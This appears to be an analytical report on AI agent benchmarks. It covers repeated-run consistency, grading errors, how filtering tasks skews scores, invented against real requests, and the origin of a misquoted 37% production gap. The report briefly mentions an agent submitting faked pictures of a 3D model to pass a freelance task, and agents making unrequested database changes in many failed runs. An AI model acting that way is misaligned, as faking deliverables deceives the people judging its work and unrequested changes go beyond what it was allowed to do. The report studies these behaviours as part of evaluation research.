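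The three models passed 37% of runs on the seven affected tasks and 51% on the others. GPT-5 had the largest gap, 32.1% against 64.5%. However, Cao counted a task as affected only if at least one run had failed, so every task that all the runs passed went into the other group, which inflates the gap. The evidence from the policy text is stronger, because Cao found the loopholes before looking at any runs.

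The retail policy's two loopholes did no harm because the software closes them. For example, the policy doesn't say whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it, but modifying an order changes its status, and the cancellation function then rejects the request. The airline's functions don't check whether a customer is entitled to a cancellation or compensation, so the agent has to interpret the rules. A company whose software leaves such decisions to staff can expect the same disagreements, and could find them early by running several models on the same cases and reading those where the models differ.

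### ThinkingBox: 507 tasks, 20 runs each

One run per task cannot distinguish an agent that never understands a task from one that sometimes makes mistakes. Li and colleagues could tell them apart because they ran 18 models 20 times on each of the 507 tasks in their benchmark, ThinkingBox-Bench, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The tasks cover retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm.

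A run must pass every check, and it fails if the agent makes any extra change to the database. Twelve of the models together passed 34% of 121,680 runs. In 43% of the failed runs, the agent made a change the task did not call for.

The table shows five of the models. The last column is the share of each model's failed runs that came from tasks it never passed.

| Model | pass@1 | Passed all 20 runs | Passed some runs | Passed no runs | Failures from tasks never passed |
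|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 tasks | 160 | 106 | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 | 70% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 | 14% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 | 22% |

Claude Opus 5 has a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. If it had the same 66.5% chance of passing every task and each run were independent, its pass^20 would be about 0.03% (0.665²⁰). Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks. Kimi-K3 falls from 57.37% to 17.60%, and its failures are spread over most of the benchmark.

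The gap between the two is wider than it looks, because only Kimi-K3's score includes credit for near misses. Opus 5's 47.53% is the share of tasks it passed in all 20 runs, while Kimi-K3's score would be 13.4% without that credit.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 5 have almost the same pass@1, but Opus 5 passed every run on nearly twice as many tasks. In CoworkerBench's three-run results, given earlier, passes are also concentrated in particular tasks, but less strongly.

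### Why an agent fails the same task 20 times

Kimi-K3 passed all but 31 of the tasks at least once. If those passes were genuine, at most 31 tasks are impossible, so at least 75 of the 106 tasks that Opus 5 never passed can be done.

Li and colleagues attribute 96% of Opus 5's failures to trouble with its functions, such as a failed lookup that it did not recover from. But they check for this cause first and give each run only one label, so a run with both a failed lookup and a misread rule counts only as function trouble.

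Some of these failures may also come from the answer key. An agent that always reads a rule differently from the task's author will fail every time, even if its reading is sensible. GPT-5 did this on another airline task in Cao's study. The policy lets agents offer a certificate to a customer with a delayed flight "after confirming the facts and changing or cancelling the reservation". GPT-5 took this to mean that a customer who keeps the reservation gets nothing, and it failed all four runs. Sierra later removed the certificate from the answer key. Li and colleagues reviewed each task by hand and excluded those with several defensible outcomes, so ThinkingBox-Bench should have fewer such cases. If a strong model always fails a task that weaker models sometimes pass, researchers should reread the policy before attributing the failure to the model.

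The simulated customer is another possible source of error. Li and colleagues had two models check 19,390 of its messages, and they flagged 6.3% as containing an unsupported or contradictory claim. Two people reviewed 60 of the flagged messages and confirmed about half. The share of flagged messages ranged from 0.4% in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B to 23.9% with GPT-5.2, so the customer's errors may lower some agents' scores more than others'.

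### What repeated runs can and cannot measure

Repeating tasks helps measure an agent's consistency but adds little precision to its average score. If all 10,140 runs were independent, the margin of error on Opus 5's 66.5% would be 0.9 points. Li and colleagues report a range of 62.8% to 70.2%, a margin about four times as large, because the runs cover only 507 different tasks. Opus 5's 1.1-point lead over GPT-5.4 is well within that margin. Teams can get a more precise average by adding tasks.

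Repeated runs also magnify the grader's mistakes. Suppose a grader wrongly fails 5% of correct runs at random. A perfect agent would have a pass@1 of 95% but a pass^20 of only 36% (0.95²⁰). If the grader instead wrongly passes 5% of incorrect runs, an agent that never completes the task would have a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

A grader with fixed rules always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but an agent words its answers differently from run to run. An agent that sometimes replies "Acadia National Park" and sometimes writes a full sentence would look unreliable on WebArena even though it was right every time. ThinkingBox-Bench avoids most of this problem by comparing databases.

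Allowing several attempts raises scores. Surfer 2 scored 69.6% on WebArena with one run per task, and 84.9% when a task counted as solved if any of ten runs succeeded. Some of that gain may come from runs that the grader wrongly passed. A company would also need a way to tell which of the ten runs was right, because it wouldn't have the benchmark's answer key.

For an important task, a company may need more runs than any of these benchmarks use. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 20 runs in a row. To be 95% confident that the failure rate on one task is below 5%, a company would need 59 passes in a row.

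## Whether narrow benchmarks overstate or understate competence

An agent that passes a benchmark task 59 times in a row is reliable at that task, but one can plausibly argue that its score overstates or understates its success rate at the job.

### The case that scores are too high

1. Real office work involves several applications, changing data and company rules.
2. A narrow benchmark leaves these out.
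3. Agents do worse when designers put them back.
4. Nothing else in the benchmark makes it harder than the job by as much.

If all four are true, the agent's score is higher than its success rate at the job.

The first premise describes an employee's job, and an agent's job may be smaller. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and collected survey answers about 86 systems in production or pilot use. In 68% of the systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. A narrow benchmark might represent such an agent's work quite well, for example if the agent only drafts replies for an employee to check.

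An agent can still break a rule or double-book a technician within ten steps. Teams also limit their agents partly because they don't trust them yet, since reliability is their biggest development problem. A company that uses a benchmark to decide whether an agent can take over a whole job needs to check how much of that job the benchmark covers. The survey dates from 2025, and many respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks, so today's agents may do longer work.

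The second premise is true of most benchmarks, but they leave out different things. τ-bench has strict rules but only a single shop database, while AutomationBench has 47 applications but records that change only when the agent acts. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) reports that only about 30% of benchmarks have realistic simulators or field-like conditions. An omission matters to a company if the company's own work includes what was left out.

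There is a lot of evidence that agents do worse under the conditions that narrow benchmarks leave out. All 13 agents on WebArena-Pro did worse on cross-site tasks, and agents broke a company rule in most of the jobs they finished on World of Workflows. On CoworkerBench, 87 of the 100 workdays have both technical checks and checks that depend on other people. Barres and colleagues found that the agent had passed every technical check in 79% of the failed runs by the three strongest setups on those workdays.

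This evidence is weaker than it looks, because adding a requirement can only lower an all-or-nothing score, and designers often write requirements to make agents fail. Comparing invented requests with real ones avoids that problem. In *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing*, Gillespie and Perry (2026) tested how well models choose among the 584 tools of a working office assistant at the software company Superhuman. GPT-4o wrote one set of requests, and users of the assistant sent the other. Neither set names the tool to use. The F1 score falls when a model picks a wrong tool or misses a right one.

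| Model | Invented requests | Real requests | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 42.1 | 27.9 | 14.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.9 | 32.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 4.4 |

Gillespie and Perry put the difference at 10 to 15 points, which fits two of the three models. The real requests contained misspellings, fragments and unclear wording. The labels may also explain part of the difference, because three linguists chose the correct tools for the real requests and may have been stricter.

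The number of tools also matters. GPT-5.4 scored 58.2 on invented requests with 51 tools and 42.1 with 584. Some of that drop comes from how the score is calculated, since the average request had 1.6 acceptable tools in the small set and 3.2 in the large one, and a model that picks one good tool loses credit for missing the others. But precision, the share of chosen tools that were right, also fell from 68% to 60%. τ-bench's shop has 15 functions, so an agent there hardly faces the difficulty of choosing among many tools.

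The fourth premise is the weakest, because many benchmarks are harder than the job in some ways. It is safest when a score is very high. The best agents reached 98% on office files in a browser, which can understate their competence by at most two points but could overstate it by far more. The best score on AutomationBench at its launch was 9.9%, which can overstate competence by at most 9.9 points.

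### The case that scores are too low

1. Some graders fail runs that did the job.
2. Some benchmarks give the agent worse tools than a company would.
3. The agent often cannot ask anyone for help or learn from earlier tasks.
4. Designers sometimes keep tasks because models failed them.
5. What the benchmark leaves out does not make the job harder by as much.

Grading errors lower scores on WebArena because wrong failures outweigh wrong passes. Benchmarks with model judges may have the opposite problem. Two reviewers went through 150 CoworkerBench runs and agreed with each other on every check. The judge's verdict differed from theirs on eight runs, all of which the judge passed and the reviewers failed. A company therefore has to know how a benchmark grades to tell whether its errors raise or lower the score.

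The MCP results of Bechard and colleagues show that poor tools lower scores. But some companies also install a standard tool list and leave it unchanged, and for them the low score is accurate. The harness also affects scores. On the 94 tasks in *AlphaEval* (2026), which come from companies' own requirements for production systems, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.41 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.45 in Codex. A company could get a different score again in its own harness.

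The difficulty of the tools explains only a little of the low scores on AutomationBench. When Shepard and Salimans replaced the raw API descriptions with Zapier's own simpler operations, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 9.6% to 12.8%.

On AutomationBench, the agent also has nobody to ask. At work, someone is usually available, since 92.5% of the systems in the survey by Pan and colleagues serve people rather than other software. Agents can also learn a company's software, as NEC's agent did from written procedures for catalogue orders. However, an agent may ask badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much worse on CRMArena-Pro when it had to get the details from a simulated user. Help also takes an employee's time, so a company should decide whether to measure how often the agent succeeds alone or how often the two succeed together.

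### What happens when designers keep the failures

Keeping only the tasks that a model fails can make a benchmark understate the model's competence. This is easy to miss because every task can be fair and every verdict correct. Suppose designers write 1,000 tasks. A model always solves 600 of them, solves 300 half of the time and never solves 100, so it scores 75% on average. If the designers run it once and drop every task it solves, about 250 tasks remain, and the model would score about 30% on them in a second run.

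| Tasks | Number | Dropped after the first run | Kept | Solved in a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solved | 600 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Solved half of the time | 300 | 150 | 150 | 75 |
| Never solved | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 75 |

The same model scores 30% on the published benchmark, completing 75 of its 250 tasks. If the 1,000 tasks represent the job, this score understates the model's competence by 45 percentage points.

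The 30% can also be mistaken for progress. The designers kept these 250 tasks because the model failed all of them in the first run, and it passes 75 in the second run without having improved. A newer version of the model would also score 30% even if it were no better.

Filtering lowers other models' scores less. A model that also solves 75% of the 1,000 tasks, but whose failures are independent of the first model's, would still score 75% on the 250. Real models share many weaknesses, so a real competitor would probably score between 30% and 75%. Filtering can therefore make the filter model look worse than an equally good competitor.

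Designers could make this effect measurable by publishing how many tasks they dropped and rerunning a sample of them. In the example, the model would solve 675 of the 750 dropped tasks (90%) in a second run. Weighting both groups by size gives the original score of 75% (0.25 × 30% + 0.75 × 90%).

Several of the benchmarks chose their tasks in ways that move scores:

| Benchmark | How the designers chose tasks | Likely effect on scores |
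|---|---|---|
| CoworkerBench | Started with 3,354 workdays and kept 100, each of which at least one of four models had failed | Lower |
| AutomationBench | Made tasks harder if they were too easy | Lower |
| World of Workflows | Built jobs from runs that break a company rule | Lower |
| CRMArena | Dropped product descriptions that GPT-4o matched to the wrong product | Higher on that task type |

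CoworkerBench's filter is milder than the one in the example because it kept any workday that at least one of the four models failed even once. The researchers also chose workdays for quality and variety, so the published numbers alone aren't enough to calculate the filter's effect.

Shepard and Salimans made easy tasks harder instead of dropping them. They tested what current models find difficult, then added irrelevant records, wrong entries with similar names, and rules that override other rules. The hidden tasks, which determine the official scores, contain more of these difficulties than the public ones. They had good reason to do this, since a benchmark that every model passes cannot distinguish between models, and such difficulties do occur in offices. But nobody has measured how often they occur, so the score does not show how often an agent would fail on ordinary requests.

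A low score on a broad benchmark does not directly measure how much narrow benchmarks overstate competence. In early 2026, the best agent scored about 74% on WebArena and the best model scored 9.9% on AutomationBench. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole 64-point difference to working across applications, because AutomationBench's designers made its tasks hard on purpose, and even a small model passed nearly all of the benchmark's simple control set.

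*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) compares six ways of selecting tasks from eight agent benchmarks and finds that testing on a subset preserves the ranking of agents better than their absolute scores. A filtered benchmark can still help a company choose between two models, as long as its designers did not use either model to filter the tasks.

### Agents in production

Results from actual use would be better evidence than either argument, but companies rarely publish them. Pan and colleagues asked how teams build and check their agents, not how often the agents succeed. Of the teams they interviewed, 75% use no formal benchmark, so they have no score to compare with results from use. They rely instead on expert feedback or A/B tests, which give different users different versions of a system. A published A/B test with a benchmark score for each version would be very useful.

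*Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. In eight runs, agents built systems that turn questions into database queries. Each system had to meet targets for accuracy on a public benchmark called Spider, for response time, and for the number of queries that fail on the production workload. Four of the eight missed the production target, while two missed the Spider target. Only two met all three:

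| Builder | Spider accuracy | Failed production queries |
|---|---|---|
| Human engineer | 79.90% | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.11% | 9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 71.57% | 6 |

Of the two successful agent systems, the one with the higher benchmark score had more failures in production. Eight runs are too few to estimate a correlation, and a query that executes can still return the wrong answer. Even so, the result shows that teams need to test on the customer's own workload before release.

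### Paid freelance work

Benchmarks can also get closer to real work by using jobs that someone paid for. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) does this with freelance projects such as designing a building, editing a video or analysing data. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

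| Published | Best agent | Projects done to a professional standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.17% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The July figure of 15.8% comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, while The Decoder gives 16.1%. *AI打工大排行* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, reports that US export controls interrupted the test after 218 projects. The Center probably ran the remaining projects later, since 16.1% matches 35 passes in 218 and 15.8% matches 38 in 240.

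Part of the rise came from the harness. In July, a second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes until it approved the work or the budget ran out. The limit was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours, so even $150 is probably cheap by comparison.

These scores also go out of date quickly. In June, Human Resources Director's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026) quoted a Scale AI researcher who did not expect a rapid jump in scores. The best score nearly quadrupled the next month, and Anthropic has released stronger models since.

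The evaluators must be human because AI graders overrated GPT-5.5 by a factor of almost three and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 2.5. The AI graders did rank the models roughly correctly. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked pictures of a 3D model, which a grader could detect only by opening the 3D model itself.

Low scores on this index are weak evidence about how well agents use business software, since an agent that cannot edit a video may still process refunds well. High scores would not prove much about whole jobs either. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on this index and two similar ones to correlate with real usefulness, but point out that the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained. The client has already decided what to ask for, and making that decision is a large part of many office jobs.

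A test from the University of California, Berkeley, covers more kinds of work. According to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* (2026), more than 250 professionals in 55 industries contributed 1,490 assignments that would take a person hours to weeks, such as preparing a legal filing. The best system, Codex with GPT-5.5, completed 26.2%. On the hardest group it completed 8.6%, and the average across systems was 2.6%. The grader gives no partial credit, so a nearly finished filing scores zero even if an employee could complete it in ten minutes.

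### The same tasks done by people

Human results help show whether a low score comes from the agent's weaknesses or from flaws in the test. Volunteers passed nearly all of their WorkArena++ tasks, so GPT-4o's near-zero score reflected weaknesses in using the software.

In CoworkerBench, professionals who took the agent's position without an AI assistant met only 39.6% of the checks. An assistant raised that by 20.2 points. Participants thought they would have met, or probably would have met, 71% of the missed checks they explained in their own jobs. If that share applied to every check the unaided professionals missed, they would meet about 83% at their own companies (39.6% + 0.71 × 60.4%).

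People may overstate their own ability in such answers, and some explanations may come from participants who had an assistant. Even so, the estimate suggests that working at an unfamiliar company against a fast clock can make people look much less competent than they are. Agents are also new to the company, so their scores may be too low as well, but probably by less, because they did not have to read against the clock.

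### Do benchmark scores predict results at work?

None of these studies correlates agents' scores on an enterprise benchmark with their success rates at companies. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper, argues for ranking agents by predictive validity, meaning how well an agent's rank on known tasks predicts its rank on new ones. It asserts that overall scores do not predict how agents would perform in use at a company. It proposes tests on held-out, different and adversarial tasks, but acknowledges that this work remains to be done.

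In tests of Superhuman's office assistant, GPT-5.1 ranked last of three models on invented requests but first on real ones, so a team relying on the invented requests would have passed over the best model. When a search program first narrowed the 584 tools to 20, the three models scored within two points of one another on real requests, so the choice of model hardly mattered. Three models are too few for a general conclusion, and the tests measured only whether a model chose the right tool, which is just the first step of a task.

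*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) reports results for six agents on 300 office tasks. Fifteen people who lead AI deployments each looked at results from 40 tasks and rated how ready the agent was on a five-point scale. A combined score for cost, speed, task success, policy compliance and consistency correlated with these ratings at 0.83, compared with 0.41 for task success alone. These experts valued reliability most, followed by compliance and cost, so a score that includes those things would naturally match their ratings better. The paper calls the ratings "production success", but although the experts' judgement may be good, their ratings do not measure results in use.

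### Where the 37% gap comes from

Companies that sell AI services often repeat the claim that agents do 37% worse in production than in the laboratory. The figure appears in Firstsource's *The benchmark is the demo. Production is the test* and Prefactor's *From Lab to Liability*, among others. Firstsource attributes it to Mehta's paper and to production data from Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Mehta did not measure the gap. The paper takes the figure from a 2024 report by AWS researchers, which it lists under the wrong authors. The report is by Shu, Das and colleagues (2024), *Towards Effective GenAI Multi-Agent Collaboration*, and it compares a single agent with a team of agents in which a supervisor hands out work to specialists. Both used Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 30 scenarios in each of three fields:

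| Field | Single agent | Team of agents | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 60% | 90% | 30 |
| Mortgages | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| Software development | 53% | 90% | 37 |

Shu and colleagues describe the largest difference as a regression of "up to 37%" for the single agent. It succeeded in 16 of 30 software scenarios (53%), against 27 (90%) for the multi-agent system. Language models played the users and simulated the results of the agents' actions, and GPT-4o graded the conversations. The experiment involved no customers and no production system, so both figures are laboratory results. Mehta's paper gives the 90% and the 53% correctly, but in the same sentence calls the 37% a gap between laboratory and production.

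The source therefore does not support the claim. Agents may well do worse in production, but this experiment does not show whether the real difference is smaller or larger than 37 points.
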